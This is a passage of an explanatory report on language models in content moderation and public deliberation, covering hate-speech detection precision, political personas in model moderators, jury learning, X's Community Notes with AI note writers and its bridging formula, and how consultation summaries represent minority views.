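In a million such tweets, 2,900 are hateful and 997,100 are not. A model that judges 95 percent of each kind correctly catches 2,755 hateful tweets and wrongly flags 49,855 others, so about 19 of every 20 flags are mistakes. It would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.3 percent of the non-hateful tweets for half of its flags to be right.

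The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and several older classifiers on the real tweets. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets, but very few of the tweets it flagged were hateful. The older classifiers also had very low precision, mostly because they flagged tweets that were rude or aggressive without attacking a protected group. Such tweets made up 38 percent of the tweets that the classifiers scored in the most hateful half percent. People who swear a lot are therefore at high risk of being wrongly flagged, as are people who quote hate speech.

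Detection was particularly poor in the non-European languages. The amount of available training text cannot fully explain this, since detection was worse in English than in several other European languages. In the researchers' simulation, about 1,000 German-speaking moderators using software to sort the posts could prevent most engagement with hateful tweets, whereas Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators. The difference reflects both the number of Arabic tweets and the quality of detection.

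Large language models do not always moderate local speech better than smaller systems. In Singapore, people often mix English with other languages in one sentence. *LionGuard 2* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the system did better on such posts than moderation systems based on language models. That version was a small classifier that worked on numerical representations of text in many languages.

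A platform could send mixed-language posts to human reviewers, but *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) warns that if some communities mix languages more than others, the extra review will delay their posts more often. A platform could report very few wrongful removals for such a community even though its members waited hours for their posts to appear.

Human moderation is not very effective either. Five months after the tweets were posted, only 20.4 percent of the hateful ones were no longer online, barely more than the share of other tweets. Tonneau and colleagues recommend that software select posts for review and people decide which to remove. Half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent that the best older classifiers scored highest, so reviewers would read 32,000 of every million posts to find about 1,450 hateful ones. This would be slow, but the software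 could not remove harmless posts on its own.

### What a political role changes

Civelli and colleagues drew their politically extreme personas from a set of 200,000. Six models each took the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire, as every one of these personas. The answers placed each persona on two scales, economic left to right and authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, the researchers then chose 400 personas with extreme and consistent answers, 100 from each corner of the compass.

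Each of the three text-only models judged the same 10,000 posts 400 times, once as each of its personas. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B averaged 80.8 percent accuracy without a persona and 81.3 percent with one. But the share of posts that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B flagged varied from 31.5 percent for authoritarian-right personas to 36.7 percent for libertarian-left ones, a difference of about 520 posts. The paper's flag rates and precision can be used to estimate how many of those additional flags were correct.

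| Llama-3.1-70B, 10,000 posts | Authoritarian right | Libertarian left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 3,150 | 3,670 | +520 |
| Rightly flagged | about 1,610 | about 1,820 | about +210 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 1,540 | about 1,850 | about +310 |
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 77.9% | −1 point |

The libertarian-left personas caught about 210 more hateful posts but wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones, which raised the false positive rate from about 20 to about 24 percent. Accuracy fell by only one point because the two changes nearly offset each other in that measure. But the extra removals do little for the users who lose harmless posts, because they mostly protect other people.

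Flagging rates did not split simply between left and right. With Llama-3.1-70B, libertarian-right personas flagged slightly more posts than authoritarian-left ones (35.2 against 34.7 percent). With Qwen2.5-32B, libertarian-left personas flagged 32.5 percent of posts, while the other three groups each flagged between 28 and 29 percent.

Personas from the same corner of the political compass agreed with each other slightly more than with personas from other corners. For Llama-3.1-70B, average agreement (kappa) was 0.878 within corners and 0.840 between them; for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.836 and 0.826. But the larger model's authoritarian-left personas agreed slightly more with libertarian-right personas, from the opposite corner, than with each other.

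The personas disagreed much more about political posts. On the 688 hateful posts about political groups, the larger Llama model's kappa was 0.583 for personas in the same corner and 0.414 for personas in different corners. At least one of the 400 personas dissented on 96 percent of these posts, although a single dissenter is likely among so many judges.

The researchers used odds ratios to compare left-wing and right-wing personas. The odds of a flag are the probability of flagging a post divided by the probability of leaving it alone. With left-wing personas, Llama-3.1-70B detected 61.2 percent of attacks on left-wingers, which gives odds of 1.58 (0.612/0.388). With right-wing personas, it detected 41.4 percent, which gives odds of 0.71. The odds ratio is therefore 2.23, although the left-wing personas flagged only about one and a half times as many attacks. A ratio above 1 means that left-wing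 personas flagged more of the attacks, and a ratio below 1 means that right-wing personas did.

| Target of the attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
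| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more attacks on everyone, including the right. In the two larger models, left-wing and right-wing personas each flagged more attacks on their own side. Civelli and colleagues suggest that larger models show more partisan bias because they imitate their personas better, but with only three models from two companies, the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences between the models.

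All 688 posts were hateful, so the odds ratios measure which attacks a persona misses. They do not show whether a right-wing persona would wrongly remove ordinary criticism of Republicans, or whether a left-wing persona would do the same for Democrats. A moderator with a political lean could well make that mistake too. Testing for it would require a matching set of harsh but permitted political posts.

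Earlier in 2025 the same group had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025) had one model, Idefics3-8B, judge memes and other posts that combine text and images as 60 extreme personas. On the memes, the average kappa was 0.863 within corners and 0.851 between them, and the researchers concluded that political position hardly mattered. They then chose 40 personas from the economic left and right and stated each one's politics in the prompt. Agreement on the memes remained high. On a more varied set of image posts from Twitter, the two sides agreed somewhat less with each other, with kappas of about 0.85 within each side and 0.81 between them.

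The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The later paper retested the same model on memes and found kappas of 0.863 and 0.843, almost the same small gap as in the earlier one. The gap is statistically significant in the later paper partly because 400 personas form 79,800 pairs, whereas 60 form only 1,770. The large effects appeared with text-only models, especially on posts about political groups.

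These were all open models from 2024, and a platform has no obvious reason to tell its moderator to be an extremist. It is easier to imagine milder uses, such as a political forum asking a model to judge as one of its members would, or a company using personas instead of a varied panel of human labellers to save money. The Llama-3.1-70B results suggest that such a company should test the model separately on attacks against each side.

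### Choosing whose judgement counts

Giving each post a single correct label hides disagreement, whether among members of a community about a slur or between left and right about an insult. Training models on how annotators' votes split barely helped in tests by Muhumuza and colleagues, and a 60/40 split doesn't show which annotators were on each side.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps each label attached to the person who gave it. The developer trains a model to predict how each labeller would judge a new post, based on the post, the person's earlier labels and their background. The platform operator then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are Black. The software draws labellers to match, predicts each one's verdict, and combines the verdicts into one. It repeats the draw many times so that the result does not depend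 on one unusual jury.

As an invented example, suppose 20 percent of Black labellers and 70 percent of other labellers would remove a post that contains the n-word. If Black people make up 12 percent of the jury, the expected share in favour of removal is 0.12 × 20 + 0.88 × 70, or 64 percent, and the post comes down. If they make up half, the share is 45 percent, and the post stays up. The decision changes at 40 percent. Under ordinary majority labelling, whoever recruits the labellers also chooses the mix of groups, usually without stating it.

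In a case in *The Consensus Trap*, a different jury changed 14 percent of decisions. This shows that the choice of jury matters in practice, but not that the new decisions were better, because the method has no right answer apart from the jury's verdict.

Because members of a group disagree as much as Chance and colleagues found, adding more of them to a jury does not guarantee a verdict that the group would accept. If 60 percent of a community would remove a post, a random jury of twelve from that community votes for removal, by at least seven to five, only about 67 percent of the time. Repeating the draw makes the result stable, but the other 40 percent then loses every such case, just as the whole community might have lost to the general public before.

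Jury learning also needs enough labels from enough people to predict individuals' judgments well. Chance and colleagues had only six people annotate the n-word posts, and recruited through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. A jury drawn from such a pool would represent a highly educated part of each community. For languages with few speakers, the labels may not exist. Personas could supply the missing labels cheaply, but their disagreements would reflect how one model portrays such people.

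Letting the operator choose the jury also carries a risk, because a platform could pick one that favours its owner's politics and still call the process inclusive. If the platform published the jury's make-up for each type of content, outsiders could object to it, which they cannot do when the choice is hidden in a training set.

Other designs use a community's knowledge without holding a vote. *Mod-Guide* (2026) presents a system that gives feedback on insensitive speech about Indigenous and religious minorities. It retrieves passages from a collection of texts from those communities, and the model bases its response on them. A community can update such a collection without retraining the model, although the texts do not identify who wrote a post.

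*Policy Over Purpose* recommends automating only the categories in which the speaker's identity does not affect the meaning, and sending the rest to people. A platform that relied on the model's confidence to find those posts would miss many of them. In Wang and Song's tests, MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84 percent of its mistakes. The platform would have to select posts by type instead, for instance by sending every post with a reclaimed slur to a reviewer who knows the community that uses it.

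## Community Notes: notes written by language models and selected by human raters

X, formerly Twitter, often leaves a misleading post up and attaches a short correction beneath it. Volunteers write these corrections through Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and other volunteers rate them "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a method known as bridging. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built similar programmes.

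Language models now write notes too, but only people rate them. By September 2026, models run by X were writing most of the notes that X showed.

### How a model earns the right to write

On 1 July 2025, X invited developers to build AI note writers. The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) quotes X's promise: "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." The first AI writer started that September, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the engineers who run the programme.

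A new AI writer has to pass a test before raters see its notes. X's software checks the writer's 50 latest notes. At least 95 percent need working links, and at least 98 percent have to pass an abuse filter. Another model scores whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. X limits each note to 280 characters and requires a link to a source. Purple text on the rating form and on the note's page identifies the note as AI-generated.

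How many notes a writer may submit depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its recent notes. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. Notes that many people rated without reaching agreement count as misses, so a developer who takes on divisive subjects tends to be allowed fewer notes.

By the end of June 2026, 65 accounts had started the test, 32 had published a note and 19 were still active. X's own system, the Community Writer, produced most of the output, writing 41 percent of all proposed notes that month and 52 percent of those shown. In September its six accounts wrote 55 percent of the notes shown and over 90 percent of all AI notes, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. Outsiders had known that bots wrote much of the published material, but not that X operated most of those bots.

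Language models have increased the number of corrections. X showed 86 percent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. Humans had proposed no note for 42 percent of the posts that displayed one in June, and models had proposed none for 30 percent.

### How X selects notes

Birdwatch originally showed a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were helpful, which meant that a large or well-organised group could push its favourites through. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, date the change to bridging to March 2022. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the method, which predicts every rating from four parts:

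predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The constant μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generous rater u usually is. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, which in practice runs roughly from political left to right. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. i_n is the part of the note's helpfulness that generosity and shared viewpoint do not explain.

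Nobody tells the software anyone's politics. It learns all these numbers from the ratings, by making the following total as small as possible:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σ i_u² + Σ i_n²) + 0.03 × (Σ f_u² + Σ f_n²)

The last two parts are penalties that keep the numbers near zero unless the ratings justify larger ones. The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints, so the software attributes a note's support to shared viewpoint wherever it can. A note gets a high i_n only if people with different viewpoints like it.

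X shows a note when its score, i_n, is at least 0.40. The 2022 version labelled a note "not helpful" if it scored −0.08 or lower, and "needs more ratings" if it scored between the two thresholds. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes further conditions in the current version, including a limit of 0.5 on how far a note's viewpoint may lie from the centre.

In this invented example, 90 raters belong to camp A, with viewpoint +1, and 10 belong to camp B, with viewpoint −1. The constant is 0.2, and all raters are equally generous. Everyone in camp A likes the first note, and everyone in camp B rejects it. Four in five members of each camp like the second note.

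For the note that only camp A loves, the ratings give 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0, so i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5. For the other note, both sums equal 0.8, so i_n = 0.6 and f_n = 0.

| | Loved by the large camp | Liked by both camps |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings in camp A | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Helpful ratings in camp B | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of helpful ratings | 90% | 80% |
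| Note's viewpoint, f_n | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's own term, i_n | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Old rule (at least 84%) | shown | not shown |
| Bridging (i_n at least 0.40) | not shown | shown |

This solution ignores the penalties. At the strength Laprevotte calculates for the current system, they lower the two scores to about 0.26 and 0.48, which leaves the verdicts unchanged. Thousands more raters from camp A who found the first note helpful would not change its verdict either.

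Twitter's early surveys suggest that bridging selected better notes than the old rule. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by the old rule. Republicans rated the bridging notes about 10 points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about 3 points. The survey used only 38 notes, and in a larger one the following April the reduction in agreement was 26 percent.

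### What bridging does for a small group

Bridging gives each camp a veto over notes that the other camp likes. This lets a minority block hostile or false notes that the majority wants to attach to the minority's posts, but it doesn't help the minority publish notes of its own.

Suppose a rumour circulates about camp B, and only members of camp B rate the correction, all of them as helpful. Their ratings are 0.8 above the constant, and the software can attribute most of that to shared viewpoint. However many of them rate the note, i_n can't rise above 0.8 / (1 + 5), or about 0.13. If their viewpoint were −0.5 instead of −1, the ceiling would be 0.36, still too low. A group whose members are spread across both camps, as wheelchair users might be, does not face this ceiling but still needs enough raters.

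Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on i_n has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If r is the average amount by which a note's ratings exceed what generosity and viewpoint predict, and k is the number of ratings, then:

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

A note with r = 0.6 scores 0.32 after 10 ratings and reaches 0.40 only after 18. Then a very generous rater, whose predicted rating was 0.8, also marks it helpful. This rating is only 0.2 above the prediction, so it lowers the average, the score drops to 0.39, and the note no longer qualifies.

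Many good notes never get enough ratings to be published. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every condition except the 0.40 threshold. A third had a high enough average rating but too few ratings. Of those at least 180 days old, 69 percent received no further ratings from qualified raters after the third day. Since late 2025, X has also run a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

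Small languages have the same shortage. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 213 million public ratings and found that X published 7.8 percent of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9 percent worldwide. When they held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 percent, and only Hindi remained below the global rate. The formula therefore seems to treat most languages alike once people rate the notes. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, points out that bridging has nothing to select if nobody writes notes in a language.

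X's formula also represents all disagreement on a single dimension. In 2022 adding a second dimension barely improved the predictions, and the developers expected to add more as the data grew. Andreou and Sirivianos found that two dimensions now fit better than one. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. This trust is largely independent of left-right politics, so two conservatives can have the same position on X's single dimension and still disagree completely about a vaccine study. If both endorse a note about the study, the formula doesn't count their endorsements as agreement across a divide.

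Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 percent of those that divided people least on the second dimension and 11.7 percent of those that divided them most. Adding the second dimension to the model would not necessarily get more of the divisive notes published, because their i_n was equally low with and without it, and some may be worse notes. But in a model with only one dimension, a note valued by people at one end of the second dimension looks much like a note that nobody values much.

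A group that disagrees with both camps can also lose its influence. After a first round of scoring, the 2022 system excluded raters whose early ratings matched its provisional verdicts less than 66 percent of the time, then scored the notes again. This test and a similar one for note authors together removed about half of all raters. The current system still filters raters by their estimated helpfulness.

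### Most notes never appear

X publishes about 9 percent of notes, and DiResta reports that 88 percent are stuck at "needs more ratings", a share that has been fairly stable for three years. More than half of the stuck notes in June 2026 had fewer than the 10 ratings effectively needed for display. Raters could not agree on many of the others.

The notes that do appear tend to come late. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports an average delay of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80 percent of its audience. Laprevotte gives a figure of 26 hours. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later disappeared, especially on high-stakes topics, and that ratings became more polarised after a note was displayed.

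Some of these disappearances follow organised campaigns. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes how the conspiracy account Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note had been rated helpful within about three hours and lost that status after about a day. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress the notes they targeted, so a veto meant to protect a minority from a majority can also let a minority keep a false claim uncorrected.

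Strong evidence does not overcome such a veto. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed the claim, and people and bots proposed notes. None of the notes passed, according to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026).

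Laprevotte proposes a rule that would publish more notes without lowering the standard of evidence. The rule compares a new note with notes that X has already published, and accepts it if its ratings are at least as strong as those of several earlier notes on eight measures, including support and opposition from each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule reproduced 75 percent of X's publications and added 35,945 more. Raters sampled from the wider population judged the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published. But the proposed rule still sorts raters into the same two sides, so it would not detect a third group.

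### Notes by models compared with notes by people

Li and Bakker (2026) make the most careful comparison of AI and human notes in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 on the same posts. X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones.

Those rates are weak evidence of quality because the model started later than people, who could write about a post at once. X gave AI writers access only after enough users had flagged the post. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the model's. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* also warns that raw display rates reflect both a note's quality and the shortage of raters.

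In Li and Bakker's analysis of individual ratings, the model's notes scored higher than human notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among centrist and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. By the paper's fitted equation, the advantage falls to zero at about +0.55 on the right of the viewpoint line and at −1.0 on the left. Raters also described the model's notes as neutral and well sourced more often than human notes, but they could see the AI label, which may have influenced them in either direction.

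To remove the effect of timing, the researchers also rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference in how many notes would have qualified for display was not statistically significant.

X's own comparison is less controlled. Miller and colleagues report that 29 percent of the ratings on Community Writer notes went to notes that X ended up showing, compared with 17 percent for the best human writers. But the human writers chose different posts from the Community Writer, which also deletes its weaker notes before they receive many ratings. Counting the deleted notes, DiResta puts its success rate at about 9 percent, similar to other leading bots and below some of the most prolific human writers.

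### Models that predict the raters

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), the plan behind the AI writers, reserved rating for humans. Their ratings would decide which notes appeared and help train better AI writers. In February 2026 X linked AI writing and human rating more closely with Collaborative Notes, in which its model Grok drafts a note and revises it as contributors rate it and suggest changes (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

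Only humans vote on notes on X, but models that predict those votes already determine which of the Community Writer's drafts people see. One model estimates which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and skips many that too few people will see. On the largest feed it discards 83 percent of posts, including about a quarter of those on which people later wrote successful notes. A version of Grok trained on past ratings then predicts whether raters would approve each draft. In June the system produced about 240,000 drafts, and models rejected about five of every six before a human saw them. The system submitted notes in about 40,000 cases, and X displayed about 3,600 of them.

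After submission, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that it predicts will fail. It can delete a note after only three ratings if its confidence is very high. A further filter compares new drafts with the Community Writer's 200 most recent successes and failures, and the failures include these deleted notes. Three hurried ratings of one note could therefore make the system less likely to submit a similar note the next day. The engineers instruct this filter to reject only drafts that repeat a specific, identifiable mistake, but they have not published how its rejections are distributed across topics or groups.

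Predicting votes saves the time of volunteers, who are the programme's scarcest resource. Laprevotte describes Supernotes, a 2025 system by De and colleagues that goes further. It merges several proposed notes into one and scores the result with a model trained to predict helpfulness. Systems that write a consensus statement for a whole group similarly rely on predicted preferences.

### If models also did the rating

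Replacing the volunteers would end the wait for ratings, and even the smallest language could have thousands of simulated raters within seconds. But their agreement would be much weaker evidence that a note is right. Suppose 100 notes contain a factual mistake and human raters overlook three in ten of them, so 30 get through. If the rating model has learned the same wrong fact as the writing model in 80 of those cases, it approves those 80 and, overlooking three in ten of the other 20, lets 86 through in total. Bridging would not catch the shared mistakes, because the same model simulates both the conservative and the progressive raters, who can share a mistake even if they disagree about everything else.

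Simulated raters could also misjudge the disagreements between groups. If they exaggerated the differences, as the tuned models did in tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues, they might reject notes that real people on both sides would accept.

X would also stop learning about new disagreements. Andreou and Sirivianos could find a second dimension only because a million people had rated notes in ways that the first dimension did not explain. A model trained on old ratings can reproduce the divisions in them, but it cannot detect that a new issue has split people who used to agree.

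Community Notes gets much of its authority from X not choosing the corrections. DiResta argues that a note from the crowd can persuade people who distrust professional fact-checkers. X owns the platform, the scoring software and the most productive note writer, so the volunteers are the only part of the process it does not control. They can reject only the notes they see, which exclude the drafts X's models turn down. X could submit a random sample of those drafts for rating and publish how many people approved, by viewpoint and by language.

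## Summarising thousands of opinions: what happens to the minority

In a public consultation, a government asks for comments on a proposal, thousands of people answer in their own words, and the officials who decide read a summary. Volunteers on X rate each note before the platform shows it to everyone, but consultations have no such step for the summary. If it leaves out someone's point, that person usually has no way to put it back.

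Consultations were losing minority views before governments used language models. According to the British Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), human researchers usually read a sample of responses, draw up a list of themes, and then mark which themes each response mentions. The department recommends a sample of 100 to 200. If 1 percent of responses express a view, a random sample of 150 has a 22 percent chance of missing it. The view then stays off the list unless a researcher notices it later.

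Polis, an open-source platform used by organisations and governments in Taiwan, Austria, New Zealand and the United States, avoids part of this problem. Participants write short comments and vote on one another's, and software identifies groups of opinion from the votes. In 2023 the developers of Polis considered adding language models. According to *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (Bhatia and Sukthankar, 2024), the developers were cautiously optimistic about using the models for summaries and other tasks, but worried about hidden biases inherited from training data.

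Moderators can also remove comments from Polis before anyone votes on them. In a conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, human moderators removed 289 of 896 comments. Bhatia and Sukthankar had Mixtral, an early open model, moderate five Polis conversations. Its decisions matched those of the human moderators poorly (an F1 score of 0.24 with the best prompt), and it rejected about 6 percent of the comments that the human moderators had accepted.

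### Government summaries

Canada's government used four language models to read the 64,600 responses to its 26-question consultation on AI in 2025. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) criticises the resulting report for making the public look more united than it was.

Britain has published much more about how well its tools work. The Incubator for AI, a British government team, built a tool called Consult. It proposes themes from all the responses to a question, and officials add, edit or remove them. A language model then marks which approved themes each response mentions. Officials see how common each theme is and can open the responses behind it. In September 2026 the team was testing Consult on a few live consultations, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), gives 2027 as the date for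 a full rollout across government.

The largest published test is the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), in which 125 people checked Consult's work on 87,738 answers to 17 questions from a consultation on health and disability benefits. In the main phase, a reviewer left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 percent of answers. When two reviewers checked the same answers separately, their final choices were identical for only 65 percent. The team concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

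That conclusion is too strong, because every reviewer started from Consult's answer. If two reviewers each independently leave 73 percent of answers unchanged, both will leave the same answer unchanged only 53 percent of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Their other answers will match only if they make the same change. Reviewers in this kind of test will nearly always agree with the starting point more than with each other, even if the starting point is mediocre.

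The Department for Transport ran a fairer test of its own tool, CAT, by having people analyse some of the responses without seeing the tool's output. CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found (75 percent). When reviewers started from CAT's list, as they do in practice, the figure was 90 percent. Seeing the list first may not explain the whole gap, because only one consultation featured in both tests and most of the responses in the blind test came from crowdworkers. CAT did well at the simpler job of marking which themes a response mentions. On about 8,600 responses, most from the blind test, its agreement with people (a kappa of 0.56) was slightly better than people's agreement with one another (0.52).

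About half of the themes that CAT proposed in the blind test were not on the human list. The department does not know how many of these were inventions and how many were real views that the researchers had missed or thought unimportant. Software that reads every response could therefore recover some minority views that researchers miss when they read only a sample.

Neither evaluation provides much evidence about small groups. When the Incubator for AI checked whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes, it left out every theme with less than 5 percent of the answers because it considered rare themes less important to the overall interpretation. On a question with 5,000 answers, a point made by 240 people would be left out of this check. The team also found almost no difference between disabled respondents and others. Reviewers decided that no listed theme fitted 4.41 percent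 of answers from disabled people and 4.39 percent of answers from people without a disability. But the margins of error imply that disabled people wrote several times as many of the answers being compared as people without a disability, so they were the majority in this consultation.

### Measuring whether a summary represents someone

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025, later revised) directly tests how summaries treat minority views. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, covers ten questions on topics including tariffs, tipping, refugees and how AI has changed people's lives. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

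Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, six people to each. Each judge first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their view (representativeness), how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers wanted to score 18 models on many summaries, and each score requires someone to compare one summary with one opinion. They first tried general language models as judges, giving them the same instructions as the human raters. None of these models' ratings reached a correlation of 0.4 with people's ratings on any of the four qualities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean no relation.

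The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgements. It takes the question, one person's opinion and the summary, and outputs four scores between 0 and 1. On the 900 judgements kept back for testing, its scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with the human scores, compared with about 0.20 for the best general model. General models do better when given examples first. With five examples, GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.42 on representativeness, compared with 0.50 for DeliberationJudge. DeliberationJudge can score a summary against 1,000 opinions in about 30 seconds, while most of the general models would need more than two hours.

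The 18 models differ little in this judge's scores. The best, GPT-5-mini, averaged 0.622 over the four qualities, and the worst, a very small model from Alibaba, averaged 0.550. Scores improved as the researchers increased the number of opinions from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving.

### Two groups that hardly overlap

For the minority test, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed the respondent's life. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States, and counted those who said yes as the minority.

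They also searched for unusual opinions automatically. Software turned each response into 384 numbers that act as coordinates, placing responses with similar meanings close together. It then compared each response's distance from its 20 nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. A response one and a half times as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs scores about 1.5, and any response scoring well above 1 is an outlier. The researchers selected the highest-scoring tenth of responses.

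They ran this search separately within each group of similar answers. For tariffs, the groups were people who expected a good effect, a bad effect or neither. An outlier on tariffs is therefore someone with an unusual reason for their position, though the position itself may be very common.

The table shows how much lower each group scored on representativeness than everyone else.

| Group | Tariffs | AI |
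|---|---|---|
| People who said their view differed from most | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Outliers in meaning | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| People chosen at random | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

The random groups were as large as the outlier groups, so group size alone does not explain the difference. The researchers repeated the outlier test on all ten questions with 300 opinions each. The gap averaged 0.036 and was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models, so an organiser could not avoid it by switching to another of them.

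The self-described minority and the outliers were mostly different people. Of everyone in either group, only about 9 percent on tariffs and 10 percent on AI were in both. The published figures suggest that on tariffs about 110 people called themselves a minority, 108 were outliers, and 18 were both. Two unrelated groups of that size would share about 12 people by chance.

People cannot see one another's answers, so they can only guess whether they are in a minority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* includes examples of wrong guesses. One person who felt out of step was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, which many others also said. Another described talking to an AI about trauma because they felt alone, although emotional support was a common theme. The outliers included someone who thought tariffs were good for conversations about race and someone who used AI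 to brew kombucha, but neither believed their opinion was unusual.

The researchers suggest that summaries miss the first group because its members write with less confidence, and the second because models concentrate on common patterns. They did not test either explanation.

Neither definition identifies the smaller side of a dispute. If 20 percent of respondents favoured tariffs for the usual reasons, they would not be outliers, and many of them might think most of the country agreed. The study therefore does not show whether summaries underrepresent the smaller side.

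### How much the gap matters

The largest gap, 0.08, is about two-thirds of a step on the 1-to-5 scale that people used to rate the summaries. The researchers fitted those ratings into the middle of the range from 0 to 1 to leave room for the comparisons, so one step equals 0.125. The gap is as large as if 64 of every 100 people in the minority had rated the summary one step lower than other people did. The outliers' gap is about a quarter to a third of a step. The largest gap is also comparable to the difference in representativeness between the best and worst of the 18 models, which was at most about 0.1.

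An average does not show how a gap is spread across individuals. A gap of 0.04 could mean that the summary reflected all 100 outliers slightly less well. It could also mean that the summary reflected 90 of them as well as anyone else and dropped the other 10 almost completely, with a gap of 0.4 each. The second case would be worse for public debate because those 10 opinions would be lost.

The judge predicts people's ratings only weakly. A correlation of 0.48 means that its scores account for a little under a quarter of the variation in those ratings. Some of the unexplained variation is unavoidable, because only one person gave each rating and people with the same opinion may rate a summary differently. The tiny gaps for the random groups confirm that random errors mostly cancel out over a hundred opinions. Models trained this way also tend to give scores close to the average, so the real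 gaps could be larger.

The random groups cannot rule out a systematic error by the judge, though. If the judge gives low scores to any oddly worded opinion, even when the summary covers it, outliers will appear underrepresented. The researchers could test this by comparing the judge's scores with those of human raters on unusual opinions alone.

A one-page summary for policymakers can reasonably leave out a rare topic such as kombucha, and a careful human writer would probably do the same, so a lower score for rare opinions is not always a fault. Because the study has no human-written summaries, it cannot separate the loss that any short summary causes from the loss that language models add. It still shows that organisers should not assume a fluent, neutral summary covers everyone equally well.

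### Whether the order of responses matters

The first version of the study also reported that models were sensitive to the order of the opinions. The revised version withdraws that finding in its analysis, although its introduction still lists order bias among the results. The researchers had two models summarise the first 500 and then all 1,000 of the new opinions, and found no consistent trend in how well the summaries represented opinions at different points in the list. The abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* on the website of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab still includes the older claim, and works that cite the first version may repeat it.

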